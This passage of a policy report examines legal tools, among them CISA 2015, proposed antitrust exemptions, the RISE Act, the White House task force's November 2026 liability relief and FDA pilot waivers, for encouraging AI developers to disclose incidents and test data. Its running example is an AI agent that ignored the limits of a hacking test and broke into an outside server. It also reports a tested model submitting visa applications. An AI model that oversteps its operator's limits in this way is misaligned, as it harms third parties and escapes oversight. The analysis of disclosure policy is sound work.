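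An evidentiary privilege can cover only part of the material. Under a 2005 federal law, American hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to specialist safety organisations. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain those analyses, but they can still obtain the patient's ordinary medical records. An AI law modelled on this one would protect the developer's analysis of why containment failed but let the injured company demand the agent's logs.

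Protecting the analysis but not the logs seems sensible, because a company worried about liability would avoid writing the analysis, while the logs exist anyway. But the logs might be enough to prove negligence, in which case the privilege would do little to protect the developer. That may be one reason state privilege laws did not noticeably increase disclosure to EPA.

A public-records exemption protects a report from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets a journalist, a rival or a plaintiff's lawyer ask a federal agency for documents it holds. The Act already exempts confidential business information. The Supreme Court decided in 2019 that this covers information a company normally keeps private, at least when the government has promised to keep it private too. Much of an incident report would probably qualify, but the developer would have to wait for an agency, and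 perhaps a judge, to agree. A statute can remove the doubt by ordering the agency to withhold the report.

The exemption does not stop anyone with a stronger right to the information than a member of the public. A plaintiff who has already sued can demand the logs directly from the developer. Congress can demand the report too, because the Freedom of Information Act does not allow agencies to withhold anything from it. Congress's access matters more than usual at the end of 2026 because Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, and Lau and colleagues describe incoming committee chairs as promising investigations of AI companies. A committee could ask in February for a report that a developer gave to a friendly agency in confidence in December.

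### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress has already combined several of these protections in one statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which the developer's lawyers would probably look at first. The Act protects companies that choose to share technical details of attacks and defences with each other or with the government. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC had announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but according to Just Security, enough doubt remained that Congress passed the Act the following year.

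The liability clauses of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protect both monitoring and sharing. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) explains that a company may monitor its own networks, or somebody else's with written consent, despite any other law, and that nobody can sue it for doing so. Nor can anybody sue it for sharing a "cyber threat indicator" under the Act's rules, which require the company to remove personal information unrelated to the threat and generally to send reports to the federal government through a system run by the Department of Homeland Security.

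So the injured company could not sue the developer for telling the government which flaw the agent had exploited, but it could still sue over the break-in. Congress wrote the Act with victims of attacks and others at risk in mind, whereas this developer is reporting an attack by its own software.

The antitrust clause lets companies exchange threat information, or help each other against a threat, for cybersecurity purposes. It doesn't let them fix prices or exchange customer lists or plans for future competition.

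The public-records clause requires federal and state agencies to refuse requests for information that companies have shared. Sharing a document with the government also doesn't waive attorney-client privilege, and the Act overrides conflicting state law, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

The clause on regulatory use, which would interest the developer most, bars federal and state governments from using shared indicators to regulate a company's "lawful activities", and expressly covers enforcement actions. A regulator could still argue that a reckless test was never lawful. A large exception for criminal cases also lets federal officials use shared indicators to investigate and prosecute listed crimes, including offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Prosecutors could therefore use the developer's report under the statute its lawyers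 worry about.

The Act also covers only some of what an AI regulator wants. A threat indicator is technical information, such as a description of a method of attack or a security flaw. The agent's route into the server would probably count, but its score on the hacking exercise and an engineer's notes on why the agent ignored the limits of the test probably would not. The Act is therefore a partial model for incident data and a poor one for evaluation data.

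The Act's protection is strong but has been unreliable, because it has lapsed twice. Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, which ended on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. On 12 November, Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). It lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed an extension on 3 February that ran to the end of September and applied retroactively to the gap. A stopgap budget law then extended the Act to 11 December 2026, and it was still in force on 5 December.

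A longer extension stalled in the Senate. The defence bill that the House passed would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A Senate vote to begin debating its own version failed in July, and debate had still not begun by November. Senator Rand Paul, the main opponent of a long renewal, wants the law to address free-speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Industry groups warned that another lapse would also endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearing house through which companies and agencies find and patch software flaws.

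It isn't clear how much the lapses reduced sharing. In Alger (2026), *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, the security executive Denis Calderone says that some organisations stopped sharing entirely in 2025 until the protections returned. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* describes the effect on sharing as limited. Neither gives figures, and they could both be right if the cautious firms were not the ones that shared most. The Act continues to protect information that companies shared before an expiry, so a lapse mainly affects new reports. An AI developer that discovered an intrusion during one of the gaps would have had good reason to wait before reporting it, while the injured company's stolen credentials stayed in use.

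### Permission to talk to rivals

The developer may also want to warn other developers. If an outside testing firm helped leave the connection open, as happened to Anthropic, that firm's other clients could have the same fault. Such a warning is probably already legal. But rivals that discuss how they test models and when they release them can appear to be colluding, and a private plaintiff who proves an antitrust violation collects triple damages.

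Chinese developers have been training models on the answers of American ones, a practice known as distillation. Chris Meserole, who runs an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter it. An article in Just Security treats such concerns as a central obstacle to cooperation, while accepting that commercial and personal rivalries play a part. The article comes from people who helped develop the legislation it recommends, so it probably doesn't understate the role of antitrust law.

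In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, tried to attach an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. His text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have protected companies that exchange information or assistance on serious AI security risks. Those risks include AI helping to build weapons, disrupting critical infrastructure or weakening people's ability to contain it. The intrusion in the example might fit the containment part, although a person, not the agent, had left the connection open.

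The amendment would also have let companies coordinate a delay in developing or releasing a model if they first sent the Attorney General and the FTC written notice of the risk and the scope of the delay. The agencies could have used the notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction, and would have had to keep it from the public. Companies that received information would have needed internal controls to stop their staff from using it for other purposes.

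Latta framed the exemption as an affirmative defence. A company that relied on it would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of what it did served another purpose. This makes it hard to disguise a cartel as a safety project, but an honest company might have to go through an expensive lawsuit before it could show that it was exempt. The exemption would also disappear if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive, so developers would still have relied partly on an agency's goodwill.

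Latta's amendment never reached a vote. The House allowed votes only on amendments that its Rules Committee had approved for debate, and the House Rules Committee Democrats' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists it only as submitted. On 23 July, two days after the House adopted that restriction, Latta and the Democrat George Whitesides introduced the proposal as a separate bill, and Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced it in the Senate.

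The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) gives companies somewhat firmer protection than the amendment did. Only the Justice Department receives notice of a delay, and it can no longer remove the exemption on its opinion alone. Companies still have to prove their defence. Even if they do, the Attorney General can get an injunction by showing a court that the companies' actions would probably increase AI security risks overall. Private plaintiffs can also still sue over anything that falls outside the exemption.

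Congress had not passed either bill by early December. Senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But the politics worsened in the autumn, when AI companies sought a broader exemption to slow development together. The administration saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Koenig's (2026) *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies had a similar worry. The objection applies most strongly to coordinated delays, which benefit whoever is already ahead, and much less to a warning about a misconfigured test network. Congress could protect such warnings without settling the argument over delays.

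Even a perfect antitrust exemption would solve only a small problem for the developer in the example. The developer could warn its rivals without fear of an antitrust suit, but the exemption would not affect the injured company's negligence claim, the FTC's investigation or any state case.

### Immunity by statute

The strongest relief is a statute that abolishes the claim. Such an immunity can bind private plaintiffs and, if Congress says so, override state law. It is also harder to withdraw than a policy. Congress can repeal it, but courts presume that a new law doesn't apply to past events unless Congress clearly says it does, so a developer that had already reported could be fairly confident of keeping its protection.

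Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed such an exchange in June 2025. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would give developers immunity from civil suits over their products' errors if they publish and update certain documents. These include a model card, which describes how the developer trained and tested the model, what it is for and where it fails, and the model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. The developer could withhold trade secrets unrelated to safety if it explained why. It would have to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new kind of failure.

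The immunity would apply only when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, used the product to serve a client. The bill's premise is that professionals who know a tool's limits can catch its mistakes. They would remain responsible for doing so, and a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis could still sue the doctor. Developers that acted recklessly or committed deliberate misconduct would get no protection. Lummis set 1 December 2025 as the Act's effective date, but Congress had not enacted it by then.

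The RISE Act is attractive as a way of obtaining evaluation data because the developer would publish its documents for everyone, not just a regulator, so doctors and outside researchers could check them against their own experience. The 30-day rule would also give the developer a reason to disclose new faults promptly, since it could lose its immunity by delaying.

The drawback is serious, though, because the developer would receive full immunity for errors it had documented but not fixed, even when a fix was cheap. This creates a risk of moral hazard, as did the environmental laws that gave complete immunity. Professionals' own liability would offset some of that risk, because a hospital that has to pay for a model's mistakes will press the developer for a better model or buy a different one.

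None of this would bar any claim against the developer whose agent entered the server. The developer was running a test that involved no professional or client, and the company that suffered the intrusion had never agreed to use the product.

Congress could write a broader immunity that covered such intrusions, but it would then have to decide who would compensate the injured company. Since the late 1980s, American families have had to bring most claims for childhood vaccine injuries first to a federal compensation programme funded by a tax on each dose, and manufacturers face far fewer lawsuits. A levy on frontier developers could fund similar compensation for victims of AI intrusions. Without some such arrangement, a broad immunity would leave the injured company to bear its own losses so that the regulator could get information. NTIA wanted affected people as well as AI companies to have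 a say in designing any safe harbour. Even the broadest American immunity would apply only in the United States.

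## The relief recommended by the White House task force in November 2026

On 12 November 2026 the White House AI task force recommended that federal agencies limit companies' regulatory liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer, which is much weaker than immunity. Five weeks earlier, the task force had threatened AI developers that were slow to report. Press accounts differ on which companies should get the relief, so whether the developer in the hacking example would benefit may depend on which account is correct.

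### From an accord to a threat

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*, the companies promised to set up internal controls to monitor what their models can do, work with outside auditors, and have an independent committee oversee the teams running the controls. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

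On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new AI task force, as Insurance Journal's *Trump Names Intelligence Chief Clayton as AI Czar, to Head Task Force* (2026) reported. The task force is called the Super Intelligence Force, and its other leaders include Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, the agency most likely to act on a developer's report.

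The task force first acted after an incident at Anthropic. A model the company was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). After Anthropic disclosed the incident, the task force declared on 9 October that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It said it would not tolerate delay but did not specify the consequences, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

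The legal basis for this demand was unclear because there was no broad federal disclosure law. The timing was also awkward because Anthropic had come forward and the government responded with a public warning. Managers at other companies could have concluded that they would receive one too if they reported.

On 15 October the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Semafor's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that the task force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reported that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

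Michael's job is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). At the November meeting, he described progress on national standards for developers' incident reports. A standard form and a known recipient could have helped in the Australian case, where OpenAI emailed a public mailbox. But neither would protect a company from the consequences of what it reported.

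### A definition of an AI incident

On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance on preparing for incidents while training or testing AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices, including expecting agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and being able to cut an agent off quickly.

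The agencies also defined an "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI. In such an incident, an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise either the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. A near miss is an event that did not compromise either but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

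The hacking example probably meets the definition of a control incident. The developer told its agent to attack a practice target, but the agent broke into a stranger's server, and the agencies' examples include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error. If the agent had instead broken into the server by following instructions that an outsider hid in a web page, the break-in would not by itself count as a control incident, because the guidance defines instructed actions to include those instructed by an attacker. Anyone drafting a relief scheme with this definition would have to decide whether to cover hijacked agents as well.

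A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, and an ordinary cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or its data. The same break-in can therefore be a control incident for the AI developer and a cybersecurity incident for the company that owns the server. Accounts of the November recommendation differ mainly over whether it would help the developer or the server's owner.

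### Who would get the relief

Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, reported that task force officials made the recommendation at a closed White House meeting, citing an administration official who asked not to be named. According to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which carried Bloomberg's story in Arabic, the aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. Officials thought that agencies' existing standards for taking action after a cyber incident might be outdated and might deter companies from sharing important information.

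On this account, the developer in the example could report its agent's intrusion and hope for more lenient treatment from the FTC. That might not be enough to persuade it to report, because with the original figures, lawsuits and lost customers made reporting cost more than staying silent, even after a full waiver. Federal relief would help more in a case like the visa applications, where the main outsider affected seems to have been the government and private lawsuits are less likely.

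Reuters described a different group, providers of critical infrastructure such as banks, energy companies and emergency services. Its report, which CNA carried, drew on a statement from an administration spokesperson. It said the task force discussed ways to encourage these providers to disclose attacks and security flaws without fearing legal consequences. The report describes a discussion of options rather than a policy recommendation.

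These providers would usually be the victims of the attacks they report. A bank might worry that reporting an attack would lead its regulator to examine its defences and find them inadequate. American banks already have to notify their main federal regulator of a serious computer incident within 36 hours, so relief might affect how much they reveal more than whether they report.

Relief for victims could also put pressure on developers. If the company whose server the agent entered felt safe reporting the intrusion, the developer would be more likely to be found out. If this doubled p, the chance of discovery, from 0.3 to 0.6, silence would cost the developer $3.6 million on average instead of $1.8 million. That would still be less than the $5 million cost of reporting, but the developer would have more reason to check its test network in the first place. The benefit would be limited because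 a victim can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

The broadest account is Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, in the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Geller reports that the task force is encouraging agencies not to take enforcement action against companies that suffer cyberattacks because AI overwhelmed their defences. He quotes the task force's reference to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". As he describes it, the relief depends on what happened to the company, and he mentions no requirement to report.

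That difference can determine whether a bank reports. For example, a bank might face a $5 million penalty for weak security and $1 million in other losses, with the same 0.3 chance of discovery if it stays silent. Silence then costs it $1.8 million on average. If the regulator waives the penalty only for banks that report, reporting costs $1 million, so the bank reports. If the regulator waives the penalty for every bank that AI attackers overwhelmed, reporting still costs $1 million but silence costs only $300,000 on average, so the bank stays silent.

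Unconditional relief might still produce some extra reports. A bank that wants to warn others or get help from the government could report without risking a penalty. But the regulator would give up its main bargaining tool. A bank that cares only about money would have less reason to report than under conditional relief, and less reason to improve its defences.

In France, Marchive (2026) described the beneficiaries as AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks, in an article titled *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (roughly, "AI: the United States wants to let the models play in peace"). This version would protect the developer in the example most directly, and it too mentions no requirement that the company report. It may be a misunderstanding, since its wording is close to Geller's except in who benefits, and the two publications belong to the same group.

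| Account | Who gets relief | Does it depend on reporting? | Effect on the developer in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, by Eastland | AI companies | Apparently | Lower federal risk if it reports |
| Reuters, carried by CNA | Critical infrastructure providers | Apparently | None directly, but the victim may report the intrusion |
| Cybersecurity Dive, by Geller | Companies whose defences AI overwhelmed | No condition mentioned | None, but the victim may escape a penalty |
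| Marchive | AI companies whose models carry out attacks | No condition mentioned | Lower federal risk, perhaps even if it stays silent |

Geller's account deserves the most weight on who the relief is for, because it quotes the task force. The quoted words describe an organisation that once had reasonable protections, which sounds like a victim. The reasoning in Bloomberg's account also fits victims rather well. The standards that agencies have used after cyber incidents mostly concern whether a company adequately protected its systems and data. AI attackers could plausibly make those standards out of date, but it is harder to see why that would excuse a developer that left its own test network connected to the internet.

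The accounts could all be partly right if the task force wanted relief for any company involved in a cyber incident, including an AI developer that was hacked. A developer whose agent attacked someone else should probably not assume the relief would cover it.

### The case for relief and the objections

The administration has given two reasons for relief, and they support different policies. The first is fairness, because AI has made attacks more dangerous and a company that had sensible defences last year may still suffer a breach today. This reason applies whether or not the company reports. The second is that companies will not share what they know if they expect regulators to use it against them, which supports relief only for companies that share.

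Good evidence supports the fairness argument. In a letter to Clayton on 17 November, the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) pointed out that AI had in October uncovered decades-old flaws in PHP, software that millions of websites use. Governments and companies took websites offline to fix the flaws. The senators added that testing and installing a fix across connected systems can take weeks or months. A regulator that penalised every company caught in that interval would punish some that had little chance to protect themselves.

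A 12-month grace period makes sense on this view, but it could weaken companies' incentive to catch up. If last year's defences are enough to avoid a penalty until November 2027, a bank could put off an expensive upgrade. A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring the bank to show it was working on better defences, or by shielding it from penalties only when no fix for the attack was available in time. Extending the grace period beyond the first year would be harder to justify, because companies would have had time to adapt.

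The senators wanted more active help. They asked the task force to bring together AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators and federal agencies to find flaws faster and spread defensive AI tools. They wanted CISA, the cybersecurity agency, to speed up adoption of those tools, but it had no place in the task force's leadership. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that experts thought leaving CISA out of the leadership could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators. If Reuters is right about the beneficiaries, those operators are the companies that the relief has to persuade.

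The most obvious objection is that the administration reversed itself. In October the task force warned developers of unspecified consequences if they reported late, and in November it asked agencies to be more lenient. Within days of the accord, the FTC had also taken preliminary steps toward legal action over product safety, and it later subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers. FTC head Ferguson, whose agency was investigating both companies, attended the November meeting where the task force recommended leniency, according to Shorouk News.

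The relief contradicts October's threat only if developers get it whether or not they report. Relief for banks and power companies would not conflict with the threat, which was aimed at developers. If only developers that report get relief, the two policies could work well together, because in Kaplow and Shavell's model a regulator needs both the threat and the discount.

However, October's threat was too vague to serve that purpose well. In the hacking example, a developer offered a full waiver would report the intrusion only if the penalty for hiding it rose from $1 million to nearly $12 million. The task force named no penalty and no law that would support one. A developer can hardly factor "unspecified consequences" into its decision, and it may reasonably suspect that they amount to another public warning.

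The recommended relief is also in tension with the administration's wider approach to AI. Eastland reported in October that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, have argued that existing liability law would be more effective than new rules. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* notes that the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting requirement at the time of the November meeting. If the government relies on liability instead of new rules to keep companies careful, and then asks regulators to impose less liability, it leaves more of the enforcement to private plaintiffs and the states.

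Bessent's position can withstand this objection, because the recommendation concerns regulators and doesn't affect private lawsuits. But his position relies heavily on unsettled law. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it remains unclear whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. If they often aren't, victims may get little from the courts, and the federal government can offer companies less relief from liability in exchange for a report.

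### What a company could rely on by early December

Suppose the developer finds the intrusion on 5 December 2026 and asks its lawyers whether the recommendation would protect it. They would have to tell it that the recommendation isn't binding. The task force urged agencies to limit liability, but each agency would still have to decide whether to do so, and none appears to have announced such a policy by that date. Officials might be quietly following the recommendation by closing cases, but the developer couldn't plan around leniency it hadn't heard about.

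A written policy could come from the Justice Department. Its super intelligence group, announced on 5 November, coordinates criminal and civil enforcement and is the department's main contact with the White House task force. The group will also recommend enforcement priorities and develop guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures, according to *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell. But the memorandum that created the group is dated 13 October, a month before the White House task force's recommendation, so it could not have been written to implement that recommendation.

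The 12 months are also ambiguous. They could cover attacks that happen, reports that companies make, or enforcement decisions that agencies take during the year. The last reading would give companies very little protection. Agencies have five years to seek most civil penalties, so one could wait until November 2027 and then bring a case over an intrusion from December 2026. A company would need the agency to promise not to pursue the incident after the period ended.

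The lawyers could not give the developer a deadline for reporting either. The October demand called for immediate disclosure, but nobody has publicly attached a time limit to the November relief. It is unclear whether a company would lose protection if it had been reckless, had broken the law before, or had waited to report until an investigation was under way. Such exclusions matter because they preserve the incentive to take care and to report early. It is also unclear whether the relief would cover incidents from before 12 November, which include most of the agent break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026.

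The recommendation does not seem to cover evaluation data. The officials at the November meeting discussed testing models before release, but that testing is voluntary and falls under a separate executive order from June 2026, according to Shorouk News. Nothing in the accounts of the recommendation suggests that the developer would get protection for sending the government its agent's scores on the hacking exercise. A company could therefore hope for some leniency if it reported an incident, but not if it shared the test results that might have helped to prevent it.

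The accord now has deadlines, which may affect developers before the relief does. On 3 December, representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met administration officials and agreed on a timetable. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. By the same date, the companies are to announce how they will introduce controls meant, among other things, to stop models from unexpectedly accessing digital systems. They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for those controls and convene an independent board committee to review compliance with the accord.

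These commitments are voluntary too, but an outside auditor could influence a developer's decision about whether to disclose more than a vague promise of leniency would. If the auditor reads the logs from test runs, it may find an intrusion that the developer missed or would have preferred to hide. The commitments reported so far have the board's committee review compliance, but they do not require the auditor to tell a regulator or the company whose server the agent entered.

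## Case-by-case waivers that require data

The White House task force recommended leniency in November 2026, but nobody specified what data a company would have to send in exchange. A regulator can settle such terms beforehand through agreements with individual companies. The regulator names the rules it will set aside, and the company agrees to supply particular data for as long as the agreement lasts. The FDA has made such agreements with makers of digital health devices, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau with a lender, and Utah with AI companies. Senator Ted Cruz wants to extend the practice across the federal government. Not all of these are strictly waivers, but the same questions apply to each: what the regulator gives up, what data it gets, who else sees the data, how long the agreement lasts and how it ends.

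### The FDA's TEMPO pilot

A company normally needs the FDA's authorisation before it can sell an app for treating high blood pressure. The FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025) lets some companies ask the agency not to enforce particular rules while they collect data on how their devices perform with real patients. Those rules can include the need for authorisation, the restrictions on studies of experimental devices, and the research rules on informed consent and ethics review.

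A company that is admitted receives a statement that the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules in question. Legally, this is enforcement discretion, so it has the weaknesses of any promise an agency can withdraw. The FDA also agrees conditions with each company, such as label warnings and record-keeping requirements.

In exchange, the company shares its performance data during the pilot and eventually uses them to apply for ordinary authorisation. The FDA asks applicants to propose performance goals, a statistical plan and a date for that application. It also asks for a schedule of interim reports, perhaps every six months, on adverse events, new risks and progress. Fixing the goals at the start matters because a company that chose its measure afterwards could pick the one that made its device look best. The FDA should also learn both how many patients used the device and how many were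 harmed, because ten bad reactions would be alarming among 100 patients but might not be among 100,000.

This bargain is easier to strike than the one in the hacking example, where keeping quiet was often a better option than reporting. A device maker outside the pilot needs the FDA's authorisation before it can lawfully sell its product for the new use. The FDA can therefore reserve an earlier start for makers that agree to share data. An AI regulator would have much less to offer, because no general federal law requires frontier developers to get approval before releasing a model or running a hacking test.

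### Why the pilot runs through Medicare

The FDA's promise covers only care under ACCESS, a Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) payment model for chronic illness. Medicare usually pays for each visit or procedure, but under ACCESS it makes recurring payments for managing a patient's condition. The total depends on whether the patient's health improves, for example through lower blood pressure.

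TechTarget's *CMS taps Verily, Noom, 150+ others to participate in ACCESS model* gives the rates through 2027 as $180 to $360 for a patient's first year in one clinical track and $90 to $210 for continued care afterwards. An organisation with 1,000 new patients could earn $180,000 to $360,000 in the first year, from which it must pay for both clinicians and technology. Some digital health leaders thought the rates too low, but CMS had chosen more than 150 organisations by April 2026, most of which had never treated Medicare patients.

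Tying the pilot to ACCESS limits how many people an unproven device can reach, because the ordinary rules still apply if a manufacturer sells the same device for the same purpose to patients outside ACCESS. It also involves a second agency, CMS, which can remove organisations that miss its standards for quality, safety or outcomes, according to its *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*.

The FDA receives data about the device, while CMS receives data about the patients' health and will publish risk-adjusted results. The FDA did not promise in its founding notice to publish the device data. An outsider may therefore see that one clinic's patients did well but be unable to tell whether the app, the clinicians or the drugs were responsible.

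Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door* explains that a care organisation using a pilot device must get "enhanced consent", which means telling patients that the device is part of an FDA pilot and that certain data will go to the agency. This partly makes up for the research consent rules that the FDA may agree not to enforce, but it is a different safeguard from ethics review, in which a committee can reject a study before anyone asks a patient to join.

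### Who can get in, and what the FDA left open

The pilot has four clinical areas, with room for up to about ten manufacturers in each:

- early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, such as high blood pressure and prediabetes
- more advanced ones, namely diabetes, chronic kidney disease and disease caused by narrowed arteries
- chronic musculoskeletal pain
- depression and anxiety

To qualify, a device must be finished, be used alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment, and pose no potential for serious risk to patients. The same criteria apply to AI devices.

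To apply, a company first emails the FDA a short statement naming its device, the intended use and the rules it wants the agency not to enforce. The FDA began taking these statements on 2 January 2026. In March it began asking selected companies for more, including evidence that the device is adequately safe and a reasonable basis for expecting it to help. The agency wants manufacturers of many sizes and types. They must be based in the United States so that inspectors can reach their records, but foreign groups can meet this requirement. Under the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company qualifies as US-based if it is a legal entity of any US state, has a federal tax number and keeps its device records at a registered American facility.

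It is less clear how much evidence counts as a reasonable basis. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises applicants, complained soon after the launch that the FDA had said little about selection beyond ruling out serious risk. The agency has since said that it will weigh the likely benefit, the quality of the data plan and how well the device's goals match the outcomes that ACCESS measures, and that participants would generally need a compliant quality management system. But it has set no minimum for evidence, such as a controlled trial or a certain number of patients. This lets the agency judge each device on its merits, but a rejected company will find it hard to know what its application lacked.

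The pilot's rules for ending participation have more serious gaps. According to Hogan Lovells, the FDA did not say how long a device could stay in, how a company would leave or be removed, or what would follow if the data were poor or inconclusive. The outer limit seems to be June 2036, when ACCESS is due to finish. A company with disappointing early results would have a reason to delay applying for authorisation, because it could keep treating patients in the meantime. The FDA could refuse to extend the agreed timetable, and officials have described the relief as limited and not a long-term substitute for authorisation. Still, a written end date would have put the burden on the company to justify more time.

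### The first four companies

The FDA announced the first company it had chosen, Dexcom, on 22 July 2026. Cadence followed on 5 August, and Limbic and SonderMind brought the total to four by 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. That is about a tenth of the roughly 40 places.

| Company | What the device does | Role of AI | Role of clinicians |
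|---|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Uses glucose readings to help screen for diabetes and guide behaviour | Generates insights from the readings | Work for separate care organisations |
| Cadence | Proposes starting or changing blood pressure drugs | Fixed rules, not machine learning | Cadence's own staff approve each change |
| Limbic | Gives talking therapy for depression or anxiety by telephone | A generative voice agent conducts the sessions | Limbic's own staff supervise and can take over |
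| SonderMind | App for depression or anxiety | None mentioned | Patients use it alongside therapy or medication |

Limbic's product, Unpacked, relies most heavily on AI. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical Device* (2026) describes how it works. When a patient speaks, one set of models checks the message for signs of danger and writes tightly limited instructions for a general-purpose language model. Another set checks the draft reply before the patient hears it. Patients with suicidal thoughts or psychotic disorders are among those who can't use the service.

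Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices past the FDA, also lists test scores for the individual models. The model that screens for suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse to others had an F1 score of 0.69 on 2,626 messages. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct and the share of dangerous messages that the model catches. If those two rates were equal, the model would have missed 31 of every 100 dangerous messages. The rates may differ, and clinicians provide additional protection, but the score makes it easy to see why the FDA would want regular reports of adverse events.

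The best evidence for the product comes from a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. The researchers assigned 227 volunteers to a session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's system. Clinicians rated the transcripts for competence without knowing who or what had conducted each session. Limbic's version averaged 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary models, and also scored higher than the human therapists. However, each volunteer had only one session, and high transcript ratings do not prove that patients get better.

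The pilot could help answer that question because ACCESS measures patients' health over months. Because the FDA admitted Limbic to the pilot, Innolitics infers that the agency found the clinical evidence sufficient to put the product on the market. But FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) warns that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the chosen devices are effective for their uses in the pilot.

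If Dexcom reports every six months from its selection, its first report will be due in late January 2027. The data may be hard to interpret. Innolitics' *Cadence Enters TEMPO* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 23,638 patients in Cadence's care programme, in which the share with blood pressure at the target rose from 21.5% to 36.6%. The study had no control group, and people often join such a programme after some unusually high readings, which tend to fall somewhat even without treatment. Only 57% of patients were still taking measurements after a year, and those who stop may be doing worse than those who continue.

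ACCESS does not automatically supply a comparison group either. The FDA seems aware of the problem, since it has told companies that they may need further evidence to get authorisation. It could learn much more from the pilot by asking some companies to phase in their devices, so that patients who start later can be compared with those who start earlier.

Cadence raises a further difficulty because it makes the software, employs the clinicians who review its proposals, and collects Medicare's payments for the results. Innolitics sees an advantage in this, because a safety problem can go from the clinic to the company's FDA file without passing between firms. Innolitics also asks how often Cadence's clinicians will reject what their employer's software suggests, and the FDA would learn a good deal by requesting that figure.

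### The no-action letter to Upstart

An earlier exchange of this kind has already ended. Upstart, a California company, uses machine learning to help decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. Its model considers education and employment as well as credit history. Using facts such as where an applicant went to college can put some racial groups at a disadvantage even if the lender never asks about race, which creates a legal risk under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the law against discrimination in lending.

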